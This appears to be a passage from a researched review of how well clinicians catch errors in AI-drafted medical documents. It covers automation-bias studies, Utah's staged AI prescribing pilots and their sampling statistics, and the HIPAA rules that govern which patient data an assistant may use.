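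The difference between the two rates suggests that in roughly three out of ten cases, a physician edited a faulty draft but left the error in. Editing is therefore poor evidence of checking, because a doctor can soften a reply's tone, shorten it and add a greeting without opening the chart.

Drafts in real use contain fewer serious errors than these did. In an earlier study, investigators at Mass General Brigham judged 7% of AI-drafted replies unsafe if nobody edited them. At that rate, a physician can send a dozen replies without seeing an unsafe draft, and may come to expect the next one to be safe.

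### Automation bias

Reviewers miss errors partly because they hurry and partly because of automation bias. The best-known experiment on this bias predates the use of language models on wards. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews that experiment and later work.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

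These figures do not apply directly to a screening clinic because the AI was simulated, its 30% error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level of experience can follow wrong advice even when the image contradicts it, but it does not measure how often they do so at work.

An older study of heart tracings suggests that clinicians defer to the computer less often in practice. According to *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, clinicians accepted the computer's reading in a quarter of the cases in which it had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs or anticoagulants.

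| Error | Reviewers | How often they got it right anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Invented splint and dressing in a discharge note | 6 emergency physicians who had just written up the case | 5 of 6 |
| Wrong computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation | Clinicians reading heart tracings | About 3 in 4 |
| Errors in draft replies to patients | 20 primary care physicians | 5 to 7 of 20 |
| Wrong suggested score for a mammogram | 27 radiologists | 20% to 46%, by experience |

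In these studies, clinicians caught anywhere from one in five to five in six errors, and the tasks differ too much for an average to be meaningful. A hospital that writes "the clinician will catch it" in a safety document is making an assumption about this rate.

Automation bias also appears with language models. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six written cases and could consult a model's suggestions if they wished. One group got the model's ordinary suggestions, while the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether training reduces automation bias, only that this course did not remove it.

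AI can mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem as well as by giving a wrong warning. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from England's health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had failed to mark was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors. But of these experiments, it most closely resembles the problem of omissions in a summary, because the readers had the evidence in front of them and the software had not drawn attention to it.

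In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. A junior doctor may check a trusted colleague's discharge summary no better than a model's, but unlike the colleague, one model can draft summaries for the whole hospital.

Reviewers also err by rejecting good advice. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult diagnostic cases and let some of them use OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model, 74% for those without it, and 92% for the model alone. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. Some may have asked poor questions, and others may have dismissed correct answers that clashed with their first impression. Telling doctors to be more sceptical would help with wrong suggestions, but it could also lead them to reject more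 correct ones.

### Whether review improves the final document

Catch rates measure only part of a reviewer's work, since a doctor who edits a draft also adds knowledge the model lacked. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process in a pilot trial at the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital. The trial randomised 21 physicians, of whom 17 took part. Eight edited AI drafts, and nine wrote from scratch using the same templates. Each produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated patients. Specialists who did not know which group each document came from scored it from 0 to 10. They also scored the unedited AI drafts.

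| Mean quality score | AI draft, edited | Written by hand | AI draft, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Referral letter | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

Editing raised a summary's score by about two points and a letter's by nearly three. In the main analysis, edited drafts scored statistically significantly higher than handwritten documents only for letters. A single specialist scored each case, so the trial could not measure agreement between specialists.

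In the Seoul study, however, independent emergency physicians rated the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited notes for correctness, 4.45 against 4.38 on a five-point scale, and higher for completeness too. Editing made the notes more concise, but it seems the physicians sometimes cut things that belonged there. The differences are tiny, the raters agreed only weakly about correctness, and the gap was no longer significant when Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first 50 cases. Still, the contrast with Kyoto makes sense, because a reviewer has less to add to a better draft and more opportunity to make it worse. The Seoul team had trained its model on discharge notes from its own hospital, while the Kyoto team used a small general-purpose model to fill in templates.

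The largest gain from pairing doctors with a model comes from cardiology. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two of nine general cardiologists assessed each patient, one alone and one with help from AMIE, Google's experimental medical system. AMIE supplied a written assessment and answered questions in a chat. Both cardiologists could look at the original scans and tracings. Specialists who did not know which cardiologist had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments written with it and 24.3% of those written without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

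Cardiologists using AMIE reported a hallucination that was likely to be clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. In one, AMIE described abnormal muscle ridges in the heart's main pumping chamber that the scan report did not mention, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it. In another, AMIE had no access to the test dates and concluded that one of two differing measurements of the heart's pumping strength must be an error. The cardiologist opened the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the two tests.

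These cardiologists were doing real review, with access to sources that the model did not have. But the trial doesn't quite establish O'Sullivan and colleagues' conclusion that cardiologists who oversee such a system identify most of its hallucinations. The 6.5% covers only hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed. The specialists rated the cardiologists' finished assessments rather than AMIE's own text, so there is no independent count of AMIE's hallucinations for comparison. Questioning the system also works only once the cardiologist suspects something, and a model that retracts statements when challenged may sometimes retract a correct one.

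A fall in total errors can also hide a poor catch rate. Suppose that cardiologists working alone make a serious error in 24 cases out of 100. With a model's help, they avoid 15 of those errors but miss 4 that the model introduced. The total falls to 13, which is clearly better for patients, but four patients are still harmed, or nearly harmed, by something no doctor would have written unaided. These invented numbers fit the trial's results, but so would many others, including a set in which the cardiologists caught every error the model introduced.

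### How far to rely on the reviewer

Preston and colleagues call clinician oversight "a fragile safeguard". They accept that reviewers often succeed, but argue that review isn't dependable because it varies with the time available, the reviewer's knowledge of the patient, the layout of the software and what the hospital expects. A hospital that buys a scribe to save time gives its doctors a reason to check quickly. Preston and colleagues also cite research across several industries suggesting that neither training nor accountability eliminates over-reliance. If so, a policy that reminds doctors of their legal duty to check will do little by itself.

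Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed 126 health professionals at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2026. Of these, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT, and mostly for referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries. They said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Almost two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

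Users who trusted the tools more tended to check less. Users who had encountered a clinically relevant error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among those who had not. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show whether encountering errors made people check more or checking more led them to find errors. If encountering errors does keep people careful, reviewers of a more accurate model would check less carefully and be more likely to miss the errors that remain.

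Clinicians may also overstate how carefully they check drafts, since saying in a survey that they check line by line is easier than doing it on a full ward. However, a doctor who skims a routine translation and reads a medication list closely is dividing her attention sensibly, yet the survey would count the translation as unchecked.

Less experienced doctors seem more likely to miss AI errors, and they also use these tools most. The physician who left the splint in the note was the least experienced of the six, and the inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often. In Timișoara, 29 of 36 residents used AI for documentation every week, compared with 12 of 34 senior physicians. The Kyoto trial showed no statistically significant difference between junior residents and other participants in how much the drafts helped, but with 17 participants it could have missed a large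 one.

There are also hints that clinicians lose skill as they use AI. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for bowel growths called adenomas. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI detector and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only the three months before and after the change, and a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. Preston and colleagues argue that doctors work out what they think partly by writing notes, so a trainee who only edits AI drafts may get less practice in the reasoning that a good reviewer needs.

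A trial in ordinary clinics provides contrary evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from specialists who had the chatbot's help with notes from those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The specialists evidently did not copy the chatbot's conclusions wholesale, which is reassuring about deference in general, but similar notes do not show what the specialists did when the chatbot was wrong.

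The evidence supports relying on review to catch errors that contradict something the clinician already knows or has in front of her. Physicians who had just handled a case deleted an invented splint from the draft, and cardiologists who had the scans challenged an invented finding. The support is much weaker when the reviewer has never met the patient, must open another screen to check, and has a confident answer ready to send. None of these studies gives a hospital a usable estimate of how often reviewers catch omissions from written summaries.

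### The time that review costs

In the Seoul emergency department, the median time to write a discharge note fell from 69.5 seconds by hand to 32 seconds with an AI draft. The department sees about 60,000 patients a year, and its own physicians discharge about 70% of them, so saving 35 seconds a note would save roughly 400 hours a year. The physicians may have been faster partly because they had seen each case before. At 240 words a minute, a common reading speed in English, a physician could read only about 130 words once in 32 seconds, with no time to open the record.

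The Kyoto physicians took longer over each document and saved less time. They took a little over seven minutes to write a discharge summary by hand and just under three to write a referral letter. Editing an AI draft took about 59 seconds less for the summary and 53 seconds more for the letter, so a doctor who writes both for the same patient would save about six seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the true effect could be a useful saving or a loss. Takayama and colleagues suggest that the physicians had more to rewrite in the letters because letters vary more in style than summaries.

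*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patient messages. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used before sending them. The drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt their burden had eased. Dartmouth researchers found that drafts often missed the clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). C4TBH adds that physicians can take longer to edit a draft than to write the reply themselves.

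The cardiologists in the AMIE trial said AMIE saved them time in half of the cases and slowed them down in about a fifth. They knew they were using it, so enthusiasm may have biased their estimates. The Romanian users estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day. Some of that saving may have come from skipped checks, since they did not check three in ten outputs line by line.

It is difficult to promise both speed and safety because careful review takes up some of the time that AI drafts save. A GP who spends two minutes checking each of thirty notes against the record needs an hour. If writing those notes by hand used to take her an hour and a half, the software still saves her thirty minutes. But if the business case assumed it would save ninety minutes, she will feel pressure to skim. Preston and colleagues add that the errors she misses take up other people's time. A receptionist or pharmacist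 may have to work out what a letter meant without having heard the conversation, and measuring only the GP's time leaves out that work.

### Designs that make checking easier

Linking each statement in a draft to the passage that supports it lets a reviewer find the source with a click instead of searching for minutes. Links could also make reviewers less likely to defer to the AI, because people defer more as its output gets harder to verify, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. Links help reviewers catch an invented allergy, because the link would be missing or would lead to a passage about something else. They also help with a shift in emphasis if the reviewer sees the original wording beside the new one. They don't help with omissions, because a missing sentence has no link.

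Written explanations from the software help less. Sánchez notes that they can increase trust without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Highlighting the statements that a fabrication filter has flagged helps doctors notice errors, because they can check those statements first. For Mrs Pritchard, a coloured line under "allergic to penicillin" would probably be enough for the doctor to notice it. But a doctor might take an unmarked paragraph as approved. In the eye-tracking study, readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked than they did when working without AI. Highlighting works best if the doctor knows which errors it cannot find, including all omissions.

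To help the doctor catch omissions before signing, the screen could use the patient's record to list the medicines that changed during the stay, the results still outstanding and the follow-up appointments, and show where the draft mentions each. A warfarin change missing from the draft would then appear with nothing beside it. This check would cover only the kinds of fact included in the list, but the kinds a discharge summary needs are fairly predictable.

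Another approach requires clinicians to write down their diagnosis or plan before they see the software's suggestion, and then to address any disagreement. This keeps the suggestion from influencing their first judgment. It suits diagnosis better than documentation, because a clinician who has already written the note doesn't need a draft. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the handwritten notes came first, which may be one reason why five of the six physicians caught the fabrication. Showing suggestions first risks over-reliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a signal of this with a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information.

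For documents, a partial version is more practical, in which the clinician writes the parts where an error would do most harm and the model drafts the rest. The team at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital does this with medication changes. Preston and colleagues recommend considering such arrangements before choosing to have the model write a full draft for someone to check. This saves less time than a full draft, but the doctor works on the parts where their knowledge matters most.

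In the last design, the reviewer has no other task at that moment. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice. It sends its notes to a primary care physician, who uses a purpose-built screen called the clinician cockpit to decide on the diagnosis and plan. The physician can do this at any time after the conversation, but the patient receives no advice until the physician authorises it. The physician's job is more clearly defined than that of a doctor who signs notes between appointments, and there is more reason to read the notes.

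The physician also has less information to work with, because she did not see the patient and the notes come from the same system whose work she is checking. The researchers tested g-AMIE with actors playing patients and judged the final, physician-approved diagnoses and plans, so the results measure how the physician and the system performed together, not the share of the system's errors that she caught. Errors in the interview itself would be the hardest for her to find. If g-AMIE never asked Mrs Pritchard whether she had been bleeding, neither the transcript nor the notes would contain an answer, and the physician would have to notice that the question was missing.

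## Reducing human review in stages: the Utah prescribing pilots

Utah is testing whether a company whose software has a good record can safely drop the kind of advance physician approval that g-AMIE requires. In the first stage of the state's prescribing pilots, a physician checks every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second stage, a physician checks every prescription afterwards, and in the third, only a sample.

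### What the state waives

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", which suspend or adjust a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field, which for prescribing is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign. A first term lasts at most 12 months, and the office can end an agreement at any time for any reason.

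Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot, signed the first prescribing agreement in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has all three signatures, despite the word "Draft" in its title. It lets Doctronic's software authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents, which state law otherwise reserves for licensed people. The division promises not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice, or some of its telehealth rules, against the company for doing this. It also promises not to discipline the physician named on the renewals merely for being the named prescriber, as long as that physician does not deal directly with patients.

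That last promise is hard to reconcile with the office's public description of the licensing standards for these professionals as "untouched". Once only a sample of renewals is reviewed, a physician could be the named prescriber on thousands that they never read, and the division would not act against their licence for that alone.

Other laws remain in force, including privacy law, the standards for clinical practice and a patient's right to sue. Utah also cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. That does not settle whether the software is a medical device. The federal exclusion for decision support covers software that helps a professional decide, but a program that sends a renewal straight to a pharmacy acts without a professional's decision.

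### How a Doctronic renewal works

The agreement sets out the process in some detail:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, and matches the name to the patient.
3. The software queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription data, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
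4. The software asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that the drug requires.
5. The software applies clinical guidelines and either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

Patients pay $4 for a renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account of the pilot by the law firm Dinsmore. The software may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 drugs and combinations that the software may renew. Warfarin is not among them, so the software could not renew it for Mrs Pritchard, but it could renew apixaban, which her ward doctor suggested instead.

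The Surescripts query guards against the kind of error in her discharge summary, where an old dose remains in one place after a doctor has changed it in another. It can catch the change only if the doctor issued a new prescription. If the doctor just told the patient to take fewer tablets, the network would still show the old dose, and the software would depend on the patient to mention the change.

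Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians. The company must label AI renewals so pharmacists recognise them. Each month Doctronic reports how many requests its software accepted and denied, how many of those a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed with the software. It must also report complaints and any harm it becomes aware of. A patient who goes to an emergency department with a side effect may never tell Doctronic, so an absence of reported harm is fairly weak evidence of safety.

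### How the agreements reduce review

Under the signed text, a physician reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. (Dinsmore gives the sample as about 10%, which is the top of that range.)

The office has since tightened the first stage. Each group of medications now needs its own 250 renewals before it can enter the next stage, and the office must approve the move. If the groups match the nine drug classes in the agreement, physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250. The office also removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache medicine butalbital from the list.

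Doctronic must measure concordance, the share of cases in which the physician agrees with the software, but its signed agreement sets no minimum. The agreement with Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, does. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the second. Legion's software also has hard stops, which are conditions it may not continue past. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

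Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced on 5 October 2026. August AI renews long-term medicines for stable adults, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness assigns diagnosis codes and drafts exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists review the plans at first. Nolla Health's software goes furthest in prescribing because it can start a treatment. Adults with mild to moderate acne photograph their faces and answer questions, and the software scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. It must stop for severe acne, pregnancy or breastfeeding, among other conditions.

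| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Renews about 190 common drugs | Renews psychiatric maintenance drugs | Starts acne creams and gels |
| Physician checks all, before the pharmacy | 250 renewals in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician checks all, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
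| Physician checks a sample | 5% to 10% a month | Random sample each month | At least 10% a month |
| Concordance needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stop |

The patient numbers for Nolla come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), which mentions one physician reviewing each early prescription. According to the state, however, two independent physicians must approve each one.

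Nolla's 95% is not necessarily laxer than Legion's 98%, because dermatologists can reasonably disagree about which cream to prescribe for the same patient. Nolla's chief executive argues that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The state also requires care pathway pilots such as Nolla's to report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and such an event returns the software to full physician review.

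### The first results

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* includes a status update from about three months into the pilot. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where physicians and the software disagreed, Doctronic itself rated the risk between none and "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

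Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the most detailed figures. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remaining cases, it required more information, such as a blood test. Physicians thought this caution was justified in 69% of those cases and excessive in 31%. The article describes the total number of cases as limited but does not give a figure.

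Out of 100 requests, the software would have renewed 72, and physicians would have objected to 6 or 7 of those. Doctronic's 91% rate would not have let it advance under either Legion's terms, which require more than 98%, or Nolla's, which require at least 95%. In October, Origo reported that physicians were still approving every renewal.

A physician may object only because they would prefer to see a recent blood test first, so an objection doesn't always mean the software was about to harm someone. But if physicians reviewed only one renewal in ten and the objection rate stayed the same, they would never see about nine in ten of the renewals they would have objected to.

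Doctronic's application had suggested much closer agreement, citing the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. That result turned out to be a poor predictor of agreement on whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug, which is a different task from deciding how to treat a new complaint.

### What 250 clean reviews can show

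Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors, *p*, could still be above zero. If errors occur independently, the chance of 250 renewals without one is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. That value is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, so finding no serious errors in the first stage is compatible with as many as 12 per 1,000 renewals.

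The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean cases. If the next 1,000 renewals are also clean, it falls to 3 ÷ 1,250, or 0.24%. Reaching 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases in total.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch half, finding no errors in 250 gives a bound of 2.4%. If they catch 30%, roughly the share that primary care physicians caught in the faulty replies to patients, the bound is about 4%.

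It also assumes that later patients resemble the first 250. Common drugs will make up most of any early batch, and a less common one might appear only five times. Five renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 45% for that drug. Requiring 250 renewals in each medication group helps, because renewals of cholesterol pills no longer count as evidence about anticoagulants, but a group can still contain drugs that the reviewers have hardly seen.

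Nolla's rule against missed hard stops has a similar weakness, because only patients who have a hard stop test it. If 10 of the first 100 patients have one and the software catches all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Running several hundred invented patients with hard stops through the software would be a better test. The state has outside firms and academic organisations stress-test the guardrails of the care pathway pilots, and they could include this test.

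### What a 10% sample finds

If 0.5% of prescriptions contain a serious error and a physician reads a random 10% of all prescriptions, then 1 in 2,000 prescriptions is both wrong and in the sample. On average, the programme would issue about 2,000 prescriptions before the first error appeared in a sample. Those 2,000 would contain about 10 errors, 9 of them unreviewed. To be 95% sure of sampling at least one error, the programme would have to issue about 6,000 prescriptions, containing about 30 errors. At a 5% sample, the low end of Doctronic's range, these numbers of prescriptions and errors would roughly double.

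A sample this size also makes it hard to detect a system that is slowly getting worse. With 2,000 renewals a month, physicians would read 200 and expect to find one error, or two if the error rate doubled. But even at the old rate, they would find two or more errors by chance in about one month in four, so two errors in a month would be weak evidence that the system had got worse.

Sampling is much better at catching a sudden, large failure. If a software update made 5% of renewals wrong, the month's sample would contain about 10 errors and the physicians would notice. But by then the software might have issued 100 wrong prescriptions. Weekly sampling would shorten the delay. Reviewing a larger share of anticoagulant renewals than of hay-fever tablet renewals would find more dangerous errors for the same effort.

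### Agreement with a physician is not correctness

Legion and Nolla must meet concordance targets, but the software and the physician can agree and both be wrong, because they work from much the same information. Suppose a patient on apixaban also takes ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding, and doesn't mention it because she buys it at a supermarket. The software approves the renewal, the physician approves it too after reading the history the software collected, and the case counts towards concordance.

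Physicians who see the software's recommendation before deciding may also favour it because of automation bias. A fairer test would have them decide first. Neither the Doctronic agreement nor the state's summaries of the other pilots mention requiring this.

Concordance also looks high when most requests are straightforward. If the physicians in Origo's figures would have renewed the prescriptions where they found the software too cautious, they would have renewed about 74% of requests. A program that approved everything would then have agreed with them about 74% of the time, compared with about 85% for Doctronic's software across renewals and refusals together. In a group where 99% of requests deserve approval, such a program would exceed Legion's first target. A more informative measure is how often the software stops the few renewals that a careful physician would refuse.

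Disagreement doesn't prove that the software was wrong. In Doctronic's urgent-care study, which the company ran itself, expert reviewers looked at the cases in which the software's diagnosis differed from the clinician's and judged the software better in 36.1% of them. If the two physicians required for Nolla record their decisions separately, the state will learn how often physicians agree with each other, which would show how demanding the 95% target is.

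Testing correctness directly would require following patients, for example by comparing their hospital admissions with those of similar patients whose own clinics renewed the same drugs. Doctronic's agreement includes an annual review of clinical outcomes, but the published conditions for reducing human review do not depend on outcomes.

### The dispute over the Doctronic pilot

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the software was live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision that requires considering the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

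The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the division and the office noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. They replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was approving every renewal, and that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch. They described the board's role as advisory and invited it to look at the concordance data and future proposals. They also objected that, under state law, public bodies are expected to deliberate in open meetings rather than by letter.

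The state's answer holds for the first phase, but the board's objection matters most in the later phases, when no physician reviews most renewals. The board's argument is also incomplete, because it compares the software with a careful reassessment that many patients may not get. Doctronic claims in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If that is right, a program that includes questions about side effects and other medicines at every renewal could be an improvement for some people. Deciding between the two positions would require an error rate for ordinary renewals in Utah clinics, which neither letter includes.

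Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the call for suspension in May. It warned that pressure to work quickly could make a physician's approval a formality, and asked medical boards to require records of when clinicians override the software. Such records would be useful, but if a reviewer almost never overrides the software, the reviewer could be inattentive or the software could be good.

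The group's letter draws on articles by Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, and by Sara Gerke and colleagues. According to Public Citizen's summary, Mello and Gerke's team both observe that the pilot's design makes physician review occasional instead of continuous, and both argue that software that prescribes autonomously is probably a medical device that needs federal scrutiny. Gerke and colleagues add that monitoring treatment and adjusting doses are better left to licensed professionals. Mello is also concerned that, after an injury, the company's contract may protect it and the patient may struggle to obtain records. The Doctronic agreement gives some support to her concern about records, because it exempts the software from the telehealth rule on making medical records available to patients, although it requires the company to log every decision.

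Responsibility for a harmful renewal is also unsettled. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out whether the company behind the software would bear the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has brought them the question. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says publicly that companies in its pilots must carry insurance against harm from the AI or self-insure, and may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use. The Doctronic agreement contained neither condition when the parties signed it, though the company says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI.

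The board has gained influence since April. It has set up a working group that comments on new proposals, and Nolla met the board before the state approved its pilot. According to HealthDay, a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, so the company will not be the only judge of whether its software is ready for less supervision.

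## Which patient data an assistant may use, and which must be blocked

A filter that hid the patient's name would stop Doctronic's software from checking Surescripts for a newer prescription, and an outdated dose might go through. The tool that drafts Mrs Pritchard's discharge summary must also be able to identify whose chart it is reading, or it may list another patient's drugs in it.

Neither US nor European law generally requires a hospital to strip identifiers from the data it uses to treat a patient. The lawfulness of a use depends on who receives the data and for what purpose. It may be lawful to enter a sentence about a named patient's warfarin into the hospital's own AI scribe but unlawful to enter the same sentence into a public chatbot. A hospital therefore needs different filter settings for different destinations.

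### HIPAA: who holds the data

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to covered entities and their business associates. Covered entities are health plans, clearinghouses that process billing data, and providers such as hospitals and doctors that send insurance claims or similar transactions electronically. Business associates are companies that handle protected health information (PHI) for a covered entity. The supplier of an AI scribe is normally a business associate.

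HIPAA's rules on using patient data apply whether or not the software uses AI, according to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), a privacy group's submission to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The hospital may use protected health information (PHI) for treatment, payment, its own operations and certain other purposes that HIPAA lists. It needs the patient's written authorisation for anything else.

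Before a supplier receives PHI, the hospital must sign a business associate agreement with it. HIPAA's regulations prescribe much of the content. Among other things, the supplier must agree to:

- use and disclose PHI only as the contract allows or the law requires;
- protect electronic PHI as HIPAA's Security Rule requires;
- report breaches and other unauthorised uses to the hospital;
- hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions;
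- help the hospital when patients ask to see or correct their records;
- return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if feasible.

The clause on subcontractors matters for AI because a scribe company may send each transcript to another company's language model, which may run in a third company's data centre. Each company needs an agreement with the one before it. If the scribe company uses the model under ordinary consumer terms, its agreement with the hospital does not make it lawful to send the transcript to the model's provider.

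Hospitals should also check whether the agreement lets the supplier de-identify PHI for its own purposes. The supplier needs the hospital's permission to do this, but EPIC notes that HIPAA stops applying to data once they are de-identified. A short clause granting that permission can therefore allow the supplier to train commercial products on the hospital's notes.

#### The minimum-necessary rule

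Even for a permitted purpose, an organisation must make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI it uses, requests or discloses to the minimum the purpose requires. EPIC describes this minimum as what is "strictly necessary", which is stricter than the regulation's wording.

The rule has a narrow exception for treatment, which covers disclosures to a health care provider and requests by one. If Mrs Pritchard's hospital were in Ohio, it could send her family doctor the full record without working out which pages the doctor needed. The exception does not cover the hospital's own use of its records. For that, the hospital must decide which staff need which data, and it can give treating doctors the whole chart if it can justify it. A transfer to a scribe company doesn't clearly fall within the exception either, because the company is not a health care provider.

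Stanford's ChatEHR fits this rule well because it lets the user choose the types of data and the time range. But too tight a limit can cause omissions. If Mrs Pritchard stayed for a week and the discharge tool received only the last three days of notes, its summary might omit that the doctor had cut her warfarin dose on the third day. The rule does not require such a limit, since a discharge summary has to cover the whole stay.

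In 2021, HHS proposed a wider exception to the minimum-necessary rule for some disclosures that coordinate an individual's care. According to National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, HHS dropped the exception from the final rule it published in November 2026, after commenters persuaded it that the change would weaken public confidence in health data privacy. A health plan whose assistant coordinates a member's care must therefore still limit what it discloses.

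### Two ways to de-identify data under HIPAA

A hospital that wants to use data outside these limits can de-identify them. The simpler route, called safe harbor, is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, both for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

1. names;
2. places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover;
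3. dates connected with the person, except the year, and all ages over 89;
4. telephone numbers;
5. fax numbers;
6. email addresses;
7. Social Security numbers;
8. medical record numbers;
9. health plan numbers;
10. account numbers;
11. certificate and licence numbers;
12. vehicle identifiers, including number plates;
13. device identifiers and serial numbers;
14. web addresses;
15. internet protocol (IP) addresses;
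16. biometric identifiers, including fingerprints and voiceprints;
17. full-face photographs and comparable images;
18. any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient.

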